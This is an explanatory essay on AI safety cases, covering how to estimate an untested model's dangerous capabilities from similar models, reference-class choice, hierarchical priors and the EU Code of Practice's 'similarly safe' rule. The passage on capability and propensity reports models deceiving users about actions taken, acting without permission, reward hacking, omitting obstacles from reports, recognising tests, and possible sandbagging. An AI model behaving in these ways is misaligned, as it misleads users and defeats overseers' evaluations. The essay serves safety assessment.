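# Estimating the capabilities of an untested AI system from similar models: how to choose and report the spread of the prior

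## Why a safety case needs an estimate for a system nobody has tested

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and cars. The United Kingdom formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Since 2024, researchers and developers have been adapting the practice to frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Much of the argument for an AI system depends on what the system can do, and the evidence for that ordinarily comes from tests. Sometimes, though, a developer has to make the argument before anyone has run the tests, and usually estimates the system's capabilities from how similar systems performed. That estimate has a margin of error, and most of the difficulty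 is in getting the margin right.

Aerospace engineers can argue for much of an aircraft's safety from their design decisions, but AI developers have far fewer such decisions to draw on. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that developers discover a model's capabilities after training rather than engineering them line by line. Developers may have settled a model's size and training data and still not know whether it will be able to break into a corporate network. The best guide available is often what similar existing models can do.

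### What an inability argument claims

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave an early and influential account of how safety cases could work for AI. It defines a safety case as a developer's argument that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period of deployment is below an acceptable level, such as 0.1%. It compares the possible arguments to reasons a diamond may be safe from a robber. The robber may be an infant, may be in jail, or may not steal, or the head of a security service may vouch for the diamond's safety. The infant illustrates the inability argument, in which the developer claims that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. This claim has to hold with every restriction removed, even if anyone could download the system and modify it.

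The argument starts with a red team (people whose job is to attack the system), which lists the strategies by which a user, or the system itself, could cause the harm. Trying those strategies would often be dangerous, so the team designs safer proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that can't do them should also be unable to carry out the strategies. The developer then has to show that the system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning (extra training on those tasks), and that fine-tuning reliably brings out what the system can do. Efforts to bring out a system's capabilities are called elicitation, which also includes prompting, tools and computing budget. The argument also requires that the system will keep failing for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as the people who might misuse it.

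A capability estimate can be used in two of these steps. One is showing that the system fails the proxy tasks. An untested system has no recorded failures, so an estimate has to take their place. The other is the claim about the future, which every inability argument needs because users find better prompts and tools and developers alter their models. To support this claim, *Safety Cases* suggests either monitoring the system after release or forecasting its capability, for instance from the relationship between training compute and performance, and then showing a comfortable margin of safety.

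A safety case that claims a system cannot cause severe harm needs a capability threshold, the level of performance above which the claim no longer holds. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues break the inability claim down into capability red lines and ask for evidence that the system crosses none of them. Google DeepMind's thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

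Inability arguments have become harder to make for the strongest models. Clymer and colleagues expected this, because they thought a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. In November 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biology and chemistry, according to the system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Google could not rule out that its own frontier model had reached several thresholds, as Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon*. But OpenAI also judged that Astra had reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement and that Sol had not. Developers can still argue inability in cases like this, for a weaker sibling model or a threshold the frontier has only just reached, but the model may be close to the threshold.

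### Systems without results of their own

The clearest case of an untested system is a planned model, which does not exist yet. OpenAI argued in September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The month before, OpenAI had kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and evaluated at smaller scale, to assess how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Its evidence about the large model therefore had to come from smaller, related models. Feakins and colleagues would go further. They object that AI safety cases are made at deployment, when the developer in effect argues that the system is safe because testing found nothing wrong, whereas safety cases in other industries start with development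 and continue until decommissioning. If they are right, estimates for untested systems will become routine, because for much of that period there is no finished model to test.

More often the target is a variant of a model that has already been tested. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) relies on the results of Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached no Critical Capability Level (CCL). Because Flash was less capable than Pro, the card concluded that it was "unlikely to reach any CCLs". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reasons similarly from a predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The developer had assessed 3.7 in full, found no material gain in the relevant domains in 3.8, and applied the same conclusion to it. Arguing from a stronger model to a weaker one is fairly safe, although a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at one thing. It is much riskier to argue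 from a weaker model to a stronger one. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card covering only GPT-5.4 Thinking. The post reported finding no public safety results for Pro, which it took to be the stronger of the two.

Cost and danger can also prevent a test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes threat simulations in which novices, some with access to a model and some without, attempt a core sequence of steps from, for example, a biological attack. These simulations require recruits and laboratory time, so a developer is unlikely to repeat them for every release. Testing for nuclear weapons capabilities is harder still. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) states that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified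 setting.

Estimation is hardest when no existing test measures the property in question. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a few of its staff, while using a model built for long-running tasks, saw failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and built new evaluations. Until those existed, no earlier model had a score on the property, so a forecaster would have had to reason from both other models and other tests.

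### A running example, and the terms it needs

In this invented example, a developer has 100 hazardous tasks. Five tested models solve 22%, 27%, 30%, 35% and 41% of them. A sixth model resembles the five, but nobody has run it on the tasks. The developer claims in its safety case that the sixth model cannot do the harmful thing, and that claim fails if the model's success rate is above 50%.

The sixth model is the target system. The other five are analogous models, which are tested models whose results serve as evidence about the target. Whether they count as analogous is a separate problem, which the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also addresses. The developer wants to use their results to set a prior, a probability distribution for the target's capability chosen before anyone tests the target. The prior gives each possible success rate a weight, for example a lot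 around 30%, less around 45% and a little beyond 50%. The spread is the width of this distribution, stated as a standard deviation or an interval.

The five scores differ partly because of sampling error, which comes from testing each model on a limited number of tasks. A model that would solve 30% of such tasks in the long run can easily solve 25 or 35 of a particular hundred. The rest of the variation is between-model spread, the amount by which true capability varies from one analogous model to another, written as the standard deviation τ (tau). Testing on more tasks would shrink the sampling error but not τ, because the models really do differ. The target will differ from its relatives too, so the width of the prior includes τ in full, while sampling error affects it only by making the five models' true capabilities less certain.

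The safety case ultimately needs an exceedance probability, which is the probability, under the prior, that the target is above the capability threshold (here 50%). This is not the probability of a catastrophe. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) stress that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate, which also depends on who would misuse the system and by what route. An exceedance probability of 2% means a 2% chance that one premise of the safety case is false. The harm that would follow has to be calculated separately, so a reviewer should not compare the 2% directly with a limit like the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues mention.

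Success rates stop at 0% and 100%, but a bell curve has no endpoints, so one drawn over percentages can give weight to impossible values such as −5%. Statisticians avoid this by working in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the success rate. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 2.2, 99% becomes about 4.6, and rates below 50% become negative. This scale also stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.4, while going from 89% to 99% is a step of 2.5, which makes sense because the second change cuts failures from 11 in 100 to 1 in 100.

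### Why the upper tail decides

An inability argument rests on how much of the prior's probability lies beyond the threshold, in the upper tail, and that amount depends heavily on the prior's width. The width would hardly matter for a single best guess about the target, which would be the centre of the prior.

A bell curve over percentage points is good enough to show the effect. If the prior has centre m and standard deviation s, and the threshold is c, the exceedance probability is 1 − Φ((c − m)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The probability therefore depends only on (c − m)/s, the number of standard deviations between the centre and the threshold. The table gives the result for three spreads and two distances. These figures are illustrative, and answering the running example requires a proper calculation from the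 five scores.

| Spread (standard deviation) | Threshold 20 points above the centre | Threshold 15 points above the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.003% | 0.13% |
| 10 points | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 15 points | 9.1% | 16% |

From the top-left entry, moving the centre five points closer to the threshold multiplies the exceedance probability by about 40, while adding five points to the spread multiplies it by about 700. Differentiating the ratio shows that a small increase in the spread changes it (c − m)/s times as much as an equal shift of the centre. A small error in the spread therefore matters twice as much as an equal error in the centre when the threshold is two standard deviations away, and four times as much when it is four standard deviations away. The centre matters more only when the threshold is less than one standard deviation away, where the exceedance probability is above 16%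 and the inability claim is already weak.

A margin of safety also means little until the developer states how much similar models differ. A margin of twenty points is large if they rarely differ by more than five, but small if they often differ by fifteen. Neither of the two Gemini cards attaches a number to "unlikely", so a reader cannot tell whether it means one chance in a thousand or one in five. A developer who wants the claim to pass also has a motive to choose a narrower spread, and a reviewer has nothing to check if the developer gives only a verbal verdict.

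In its framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it, even without direct evidence that they had. A best guess below the threshold was therefore not enough to treat a model as below it, because the tail of the estimate could still cross the threshold.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

All of this concerns capability, which is what a system can do. Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it cheats on a test or admits a mistake to its user. An inability argument deliberately leaves out propensity by assuming that the user or the system is trying to cause the harm. Arguments that a system is trustworthy depend entirely on propensity.

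Similar models are a weaker guide to propensity than to capability. Capability depends a good deal on things that similar models share, such as the scale of their training. Propensity seems to depend more on the details of late training, such as which habits happened to earn reward, and it can change from one version to the next. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model was more deceptive than its direct predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about which actions it had and had not taken. It was also more willing to continue a task without asking the user's permission. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI still hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, which suggests that the company blamed the later training. A forecast based on GPT-6 Astra, the closest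 model available, would have underestimated both tendencies.

Models from different developers can differ greatly. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits gaps in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. Over 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Google DeepMind had cleared Gemini 3.8 Flash on capability by comparing it with its predecessor. That comparison may have been sound, but it would not have revealed the reward hacking.

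The analogy sometimes holds for propensity. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, though they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. This makes test results for propensity weaker evidence, even about the tested model.

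Propensity can also affect the capability scores. *Safety Cases* raises the possibility that advanced systems will deliberately perform below their ability (sandbag), and ordinary under-elicitation can lower scores unintentionally. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. On that view, the five scores in the running example are lower bounds, and a prior centred on them is too low.

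## Choosing which tested models count as analogous

The five scores in the running example are evidence about the sixth model only if the five models resemble it in ways that matter for the hazardous tasks. Someone has to judge whether they do, and that judgement affects both the centre and the spread of the prior. A developer who chooses the models loosely, or after seeing the scores, can get very different exceedance probabilities from the same test results.

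### Comparing models before looking at their scores

The developer first writes down the property to estimate and the conditions under which the safety claim must hold. "Cyber capability" is too vague a property, so the running example uses the success rate on 100 particular tasks. Its conditions include the tools the model gets, how long it may work on each task, and whether users will be able to fine-tune it.

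These conditions can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores for two models at three levels of reasoning effort. On AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, the larger gpt-oss-120b solved 50.4% of the problems at low effort and 92.5% at high effort, without tools. The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 91.7% at high effort, more than the larger model's 80.0% at medium effort. Each entry on the list of candidates should therefore be a model together with its settings. A product name is not specific enough, because it can cover several models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 distinguishes main, thinking, mini and nano versions, as well as a setting of the thinking model that uses extra computing power in parallel.

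The list should include every model, from any developer, that has results on the property under roughly the right conditions. The developer then compares each candidate with the target on architecture, training data, training compute, post-training (the reinforcement learning and other training that follows the main run), tools and elicitation. Elicitation often differs, so the developer usually also needs to widen the spread. The table compares the two gpt-oss models in this way, using details from OpenAI's model card. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and these two models use only some of them at any moment.

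| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 36 layers, 116.8 billion parameters, 5.1 billion active | 24 layers, 20.9 billion parameters, 3.6 billion active |
| Training data | Text only, filtered for hazardous biology | Same |
| Training compute | 2.1 million GPU-hours | Almost ten times less |
| Post-training | Reinforcement learning similar to that used for OpenAI's o3 | Same |
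| Tools | Web browser, Python, functions supplied by users | Same |
| Elicitation | Low, medium or high reasoning effort | Same |

These two models are closely related, but how well one predicts the other depends on the property being measured. At high effort and without tools, the larger model leads by 8.6 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair faults in real software, it leads by only 1.7 points. It scores 30.0 on the hardest health questions, against 10.8 for the smaller model, but the smaller model is slightly ahead on AIME 2025 with tools, at 98.7% to 97.9%. OpenAI attributes the gap on knowledge-heavy questions to size. A developer estimating a model's knowledge of pathogens might therefore need to choose a different set of analogous models, from the same candidates, than one estimating its skill at writing exploits.

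Once the comparison is done, the developer writes an inclusion rule using only these features. In the running example, the rule might admit every model that has been run on the 100 tasks with the same tools and time limit, finished training within the past year, and used between a third and three times the target's training compute. These cutoffs are partly arbitrary, so it is better to fix them before looking at the scores. Developers often know the scores already because they ran the tests. In that case, a colleague who hasn't seen the scores can write the rule, or the developer can at least show the results under other reasonable rules. The safety case should list each excluded candidate and the feature that excluded it, so that a reviewer can tell whether a high-scoring model was left out for a good reason.

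### When the target can stand in for the others

The aim is to choose models that can fairly be assumed exchangeable with the target, meaning that nothing known before testing distinguishes the target from them. Formally, if θ₁ to θ₅ are the true capabilities of the five tested models and θ₆ is the target's, the six are exchangeable if the developer's joint probability distribution for them stays the same however the labels are shuffled.

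Exchangeability doesn't require the models to be equally capable, or their capabilities to be independent. Learning that the first five solve about 30% of the tasks should change what a developer expects of the sixth. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, proved that if an exchangeable sequence could continue indefinitely, its members behave like independent draws from a common distribution of unknown shape. This result lets a developer estimate a centre and a spread from five models and apply both to a sixth.

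A developer can check whether it believes the six models are exchangeable by asking how likely the target is to be the most capable. If they are exchangeable, each model is equally likely to be the most capable (ignoring ties), so the target's chance is one in six. A developer who would bet at even odds that the target will be the most capable doesn't believe the models are exchangeable, and shouldn't use a prior that assumes they are.

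New flagship models will usually fail this check, because their developers build them to be better than earlier models. The developer can adjust for this known difference. If scores among the tested models rise with training compute, the developer can estimate that trend and then needs exchangeability only for the deviations from it. Alternatively, the developer can argue for an upper bound on the target's capability by showing that it is no more capable than some model already judged safe.

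### The European Union's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The most developed official rule takes the second approach. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. Appendix 2 of its Safety and Security chapter lets a developer carry over part of the assessment of one model, the "safe reference model", to another that is "similarly safe or safer". The developer compares the two models separately for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a model could qualify for one risk and not another.

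A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, its risks came out as acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has its report.
- The provider can see enough of how the model works, including its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the provider's own models. For anyone else's model, the provider gets the same presumption only with all the information a full assessment would need, including the parameters.
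- Nothing else gives reasonable grounds to think the model's risks unacceptable.

Older models can meet the first condition without a full assessment under the Code. Most competitors' models fail the second in practice, because companies rarely share that much. A provider will therefore normally compare a new model with one of its own.

The new model must also meet three conditions. First, after working through the ways the model could cause harm, the provider must not reasonably foresee any scenario materially different from those for the reference model. Second, the new model must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark (a quick test that needs few resources), "within a negligible margin of error", although the provider may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk. Third, there must be no known difference, for instance in architecture,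 tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and no other reasonable ground to think it greater.

Samwald and colleagues require "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error and missing information about the reference model. They don't say how wide, and the right width depends heavily on the benchmark. Suppose two models each answer about half of a 100-question benchmark correctly. If their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so the new model would have to score about 12 points lower for the provider to be 95% confident that it wasn't the better model. With 1,000 questions, about 4 points would be enough. Testing both models on the same questions usually reduces the margin needed, because some of the error cancels out.

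Requiring *every* score to be no higher also makes the tolerance important. If a new model were exactly as capable as its reference on five benchmarks, chance would put it ahead on each one about half the time, so with no tolerance it would pass all five only about once in 32 attempts. A provider therefore needs some tolerance to recognize equally capable models, but a wide tolerance also accepts models that are slightly more capable than the reference. The Code leaves this trade-off to the provider, subject to review by the AI Office.

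If the model passes, the provider no longer has to bring in independent outside evaluators before release, or give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider identified, the provider also doesn't have to update the model's safety report every six months, which the Code otherwise requires for the provider's most capable models. Nor does the provider have to publish a summary of that report. It still has to explain to the AI Office how both models meet their conditions.

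Most of these savings come from reducing outside scrutiny, in cases where the conclusion rests on the provider's own judgement of similarity. The provider still has to run the benchmarks, and the Code refers only in general terms to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows one way a developer could specify these reductions. It allows lighter evaluations that confirm the model stays within established bounds, but still requires monitoring for unexpected capabilities and a full assessment of any risk on which the model doesn't qualify. It gives no number for the margin either.

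If the reference model later loses its status, perhaps because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the provider has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. Six months is a long time in this field, and the appendix doesn't require the provider to withdraw the dependent model in the meantime. Other parts of the Code require action if the provider finds the dependent model's own risks unacceptable.

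The rule is one-sided because it covers models up to slightly above the reference model's level, but not clearly more capable ones. This avoids having to estimate τ, the between-model spread, which would be impossible from a single reference model. However, the rule works only if models rank in the same order on cheap benchmarks as on the dangerous capability, and the gpt-oss scores show that the order of two models can change from one test to another. The rule also does not help with a new flagship model, for which a developer needs an estimate and not just a bound.

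Samwald and colleagues apply a looser standard of similarity when evidence from another model suggests danger. They define a "similar model" as one assumed, based on public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities, tendencies and means of acting. It can be a competitor's model. A serious incident involving a similar model can oblige a provider to update its own report. This asymmetry seems right to me because a false reassurance could do much more harm than the extra work caused by a false alarm.

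No later guidance has specified the margin. A statement issued with the final Code, carried in *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, asked the AI Office to keep publishing advice on how to comply. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentioned no guidance on Appendix 2, though it described a taskforce of signatories chaired by the AI Office. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the taskforce's July 2026 meeting covered monitoring after release, copyright, and developers who cite a rival's unsafe release as a reason to go further themselves. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Without guidance, providers who rely on Appendix 2 must choose and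 defend their own margin.

### How developers carry findings from one model to another

OpenAI's joint release of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b shows how heavily a release of two models can rely on tests of one. OpenAI evaluated the capabilities of gpt-oss-120b and found it below the High threshold in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement. It then fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in the first two areas, as an attacker might, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even these copies did not reach High. The model card's introduction reports all these findings for gpt-oss-120b and no separate finding for gpt-oss-20b.

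Outside reviewers also focused on the larger model. METR (2025) examined whether OpenAI's fine-tuning method could show what a malicious actor might achieve with gpt-oss-120b, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days.

A reader who wants to extend these results to gpt-oss-20b has to argue that it is no more dangerous than gpt-oss-120b. That is plausible for biology, where knowledge matters and the smaller model has less of it. The argument is weaker for cybersecurity, because the two models are so close on coding. This wouldn't matter if gpt-oss-120b were far below the High threshold, but readers can't tell how far below it is from a finding of "below High".

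OpenAI also relied on an argument of this kind within the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), its paper on the fine-tuning experiments, left out self-improvement on the grounds that the model was not close to High in that category and a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to help much. So for self-improvement OpenAI tested the ordinary model and inferred the result for a fine-tuned one. The inference correctly considers both the distance to the threshold and how much a variant could differ, but the paper's summary of it gives no number for either.

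Google DeepMind's argument for Gemini 3 Flash, described earlier, fits the EU's rule. Its argument for Gemini 3.8 Flash relied on that model's predecessor, which works only if the gains between versions are small, and small gains can add up. If ten successive versions each improve by one point and each model card compares its model only with the version before, the last model is ten points ahead of the only one anybody tested thoroughly. Google DeepMind's chain of comparisons had only one link. The EU's rule limits such chains for newer models by requiring a full assessment of the reference model.

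OpenAI has handled other releases differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran its full suite of safety evaluations on that model itself before release, with targeted red-teaming in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a family of three models, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and concludes that none reaches High in self-improvement. Extending a High rating from a flagship to smaller models in its family is cautious, since the likely mistake is applying more safeguards than they need. Extending a finding that a model is below a threshold needs better evidence, because it risks applying too few.

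Sometimes the obvious reference model doesn't exist or doesn't qualify. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main model for comparison because no GPT-5.3 Thinking exists. If GPT-5.4 Pro is materially stronger than Thinking, as the LessWrong post mentioned earlier supposed, a provider couldn't use Thinking as the reference for Pro under the EU's rule.

### The reference class problem

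The target model belongs to many groups at once. The sixth model in the running example might come from a particular company, be a particular size, and have had unusually long training on code. Each of these traits picks out a different set of similar models, and their scores can lead to different estimates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and even a careful developer can't avoid it.

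Many philosophers have treated the reference class problem as a difficulty for frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some class of cases. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main accounts of probability, including subjectivist ones, face versions of it as well, so a developer would not avoid it by calling the prior a degree of belief. He accepts that some accounts do avoid the problem, but only by leaving it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide their decisions. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise locates the real difficulty in deciding which objective considerations should constrain a degree of belief. This is also the practical question for a safety case, since a reviewer needs some reason to accept the developer's prior over a more pessimistic one.

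One traditional answer, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but with AI models narrowness and reliability quickly conflict. Each extra feature the class requires makes its members more like the target but leaves fewer of them, and a class of two very similar models gives almost no information about spread.

Ideally, every subgroup of the class would have the same probability as the whole, so no further division could improve it. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* points out that finite data can't confirm this, since there are too many possible ways to divide the class. The paper gives more reason for optimism about making many predictions at once, where statistical methods can keep the problem small, but it doesn't claim to solve it for an individual case. A developer with five tested models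 and one target is close to the individual case.

The developer can calculate the answer under several defensible classes and report all of them. Suppose the 22% model belongs to an earlier generation and the three highest-scoring models come from the same company as the target. The table shows four possible classes. The bell-curve column treats the mean and standard deviation of the scores as exact. The last column uses Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails to allow for the error in estimating both from only a few models. All the figures are rough because they use percentage points and don't separate sampling error from the differences between models.

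| Models in the class | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance above 50%, bell curve | Chance above 50%, Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 31.0% | 7.3 points | 0.47% | 3.8% |
| Without the 22% model | 33.3% | 6.1 points | 0.31% | 4.6% |
| Same company (30%, 35%, 41%) | 35.3% | 5.5 points | 0.39% | 7.4% |
| Without the 41% model | 28.5% | 5.4 points | 0.004% | 1.9% |

A reviewer can't assume that leaving out a weak model makes the estimate more conservative. Dropping the 22% model raises the average by more than two points, but on the bell curve it lowers the exceedance probability, because the four remaining scores are closer together and the smaller spread outweighs the higher average. With Student's t, dropping it raises the probability, because four models are weaker evidence about the spread than five.

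The last row shows why developers have to set the inclusion rule before they see the scores. A developer could probably find a respectable reason to exclude the 41% model, such as a difference in its training data. Excluding it cuts the exceedance probability by a factor of more than 100 under the bell curve and by half under Student's t.

Under Student's t, the estimated chance that the target is above the threshold ranges from 1.9% to 7.4% across the four classes. If the safety case allowed a 10% chance, the choice among these classes wouldn't affect the decision. If the limit were 5%, the claim would pass under three classes and fail under the one containing only the company's own models, which many people would consider the closest relatives. Averaging the four figures would hide that disagreement. The developer should either accept the 7.4% or explain, from features of the models and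 not from their scores, why that class is wrong.

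## Turning the scores of analogous models into a prior

Once a developer has chosen the analogous models, the standard way to turn their scores into a distribution for the target is to use a hierarchical model. This treats each score as a noisy measurement of an AI model's true capability, and the true capabilities as draws from one common distribution. Most of the method below comes from medical statisticians, who use hierarchical models in meta-analysis to combine several studies of one question. They often have to predict the result of a new study from a handful of earlier ones.

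### From five scores to a centre and a spread

Let θᵢ be the true success rate of model i in log-odds, meaning the rate it would reach over an unlimited supply of tasks like the 100 in the running example. Let yᵢ be the log-odds of the score it actually got. The first level of the model adds sampling error to the true rate:

yᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ, with eᵢ ~ N(0, σᵢ²)

The second level describes how the true rates vary from one model to another:

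θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²)

N(a, b) is a bell curve with mean a and variance b, so μ is the average capability of models of this kind and τ is the spread between models. The target has no score, so the first equation doesn't apply to it. Its capability is one more draw from the second level, θ₆ ~ N(μ, τ²).

Exchangeability justifies treating the target as another draw from the same distribution, but the normal shape of that distribution is a separate assumption, and five scores are far too few to check it. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, call normality a strong assumption that analysts usually make without convincing evidence.

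Each score reflects both differences between models and sampling error, so its variance around μ is τ² + σᵢ². To estimate τ, the developer calculates the variance of the observed scores, subtracts the variance expected from sampling error alone, and treats the rest as τ². In log-odds, the score of a model that solves a share p of n tasks has a sampling variance of about 1/(np(1−p)).

| Score on 100 tasks | Log-odds | Sampling variance |
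|---|---|---|
| 22% | −1.266 | 0.058 |
| 27% | −0.995 | 0.051 |
| 30% | −0.847 | 0.048 |
| 35% | −0.619 | 0.044 |
| 41% | −0.364 | 0.041 |
| Average | −0.818 | 0.048 |

The rest of the calculation takes five steps, with every figure rounded from the full working:

1. The average log-odds is −0.82, which corresponds to a success rate of 31%. This is the centre of the prior.
2. The squared distances of the five log-odds from their average add up to 0.478. Dividing by four (one less than the number of models) gives an observed variance of 0.120.
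3. Subtracting the average sampling variance of 0.048 leaves 0.071 for τ², so τ is about 0.27. Near a success rate of 31% that is a little under 6 percentage points.
4. The average is itself uncertain, because it comes from only five models. Its variance is 0.120/5, or 0.024.
5. The target's variance is the sum of the last two results, 0.071 + 0.024 = 0.095. Its square root, about 0.31, is the standard deviation of the prior.

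The 50% threshold is 0 in log-odds, which is 0.82/0.31, or about 2.65, standard deviations above the centre of the prior. Under a normal distribution, the probability of exceeding the threshold is about 0.4%. The prior puts 95% of its weight on success rates between 19% and 45%.

The same statistical model also changes the estimates for the five tested models. An unusually high or low score is probably partly due to luck, so the best estimate is about 37% for the model that scored 41% and about 26% for the one that scored 22%. This adjustment is called shrinkage. Sampling error also makes the observed results more spread out than the true values, which is why Higgins and colleagues warn against using the raw spread as a forecast.

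### Uncertainty about the average and uncertainty about a new model

A common mistake is to stop at step 4. The average of the five models has a standard error of 0.155, which software for combining results often displays most prominently. This figure measures how well the developer knows μ, but the developer needs to know where a single new model might fall. A new model can be well above or below μ even when μ is known exactly.

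Adding analogous models reduces the standard error of the average towards zero, but the spread for the target never falls below τ. The table assumes that further models would vary as much as the first five.

| Number of analogous models | Standard error of the average | Standard deviation for the target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.155 | 0.308 |
| 20 | 0.077 | 0.278 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.269 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.267 |

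Using 0.155 as the spread of the prior would put the threshold more than five standard deviations away and make the chance of exceeding it about 1 in 16 million. The correct chance on the same bell curve is about 1 in 250. A reviewer can catch this mistake by asking whether the stated spread would keep shrinking if the developer added more models.

Uncertainty about the average effect is easy to confuse with variation in the true effects between studies, partly because the usual summary chart in medical research doesn't show an estimate of that variation, as Guddat, Grouven and colleagues (2012) observe in *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses*. Higgins and colleagues illustrate the difference with 14 studies that compared how well people with eating disorders and healthy people switched between tasks. The 95% interval for the average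 deficit in people with eating disorders ran from 0.19 to 0.53 standard deviations, while the interval for the true deficit in a new study ran from −0.01 to 0.74. The evidence for an average deficit was therefore strong, but the deficit in a new study could still be close to zero.

The same algebra applies when tasks take the place of models. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of an agent's average score over M tasks as the sum of the between-task and run-to-run variances, divided by M. Repeating each task many times removes only the run-to-run part. A developer who runs 100 tasks ten times each therefore has less information than one who runs 1,000 different tasks, and shouldn't enter n = 1,000 in the formula for sampling variance.

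### Why 0.4% is too confident

The bell-curve calculation assumes that τ is exactly 0.27, but five scores determine τ very poorly. An approximate 95% interval for it runs from zero to about 0.97. If τ were 0.6, five scores would still be at least this close together about 12% of the time. With that value of τ, the standard deviation for the target would be about 0.66 and its exceedance probability would be about 11%.

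Higgins and colleagues propose a simple allowance for this uncertainty. They replace the bell curve with Student's t distribution, using k − 2 degrees of freedom for k studies. With the average written as m and its standard error as SE, the 95% prediction interval is

m ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where t is the 97.5% point of that distribution. For five models there are 3 degrees of freedom and t is 3.18, compared with 1.96 for a bell curve. The interval for the target widens to between 14% and 54%, and the exceedance probability rises from 0.4% to about 4%. The rough calculation in percentage points in the previous section gave similar figures for all five models, though partly by luck, because its simplifications happened to offset one another.

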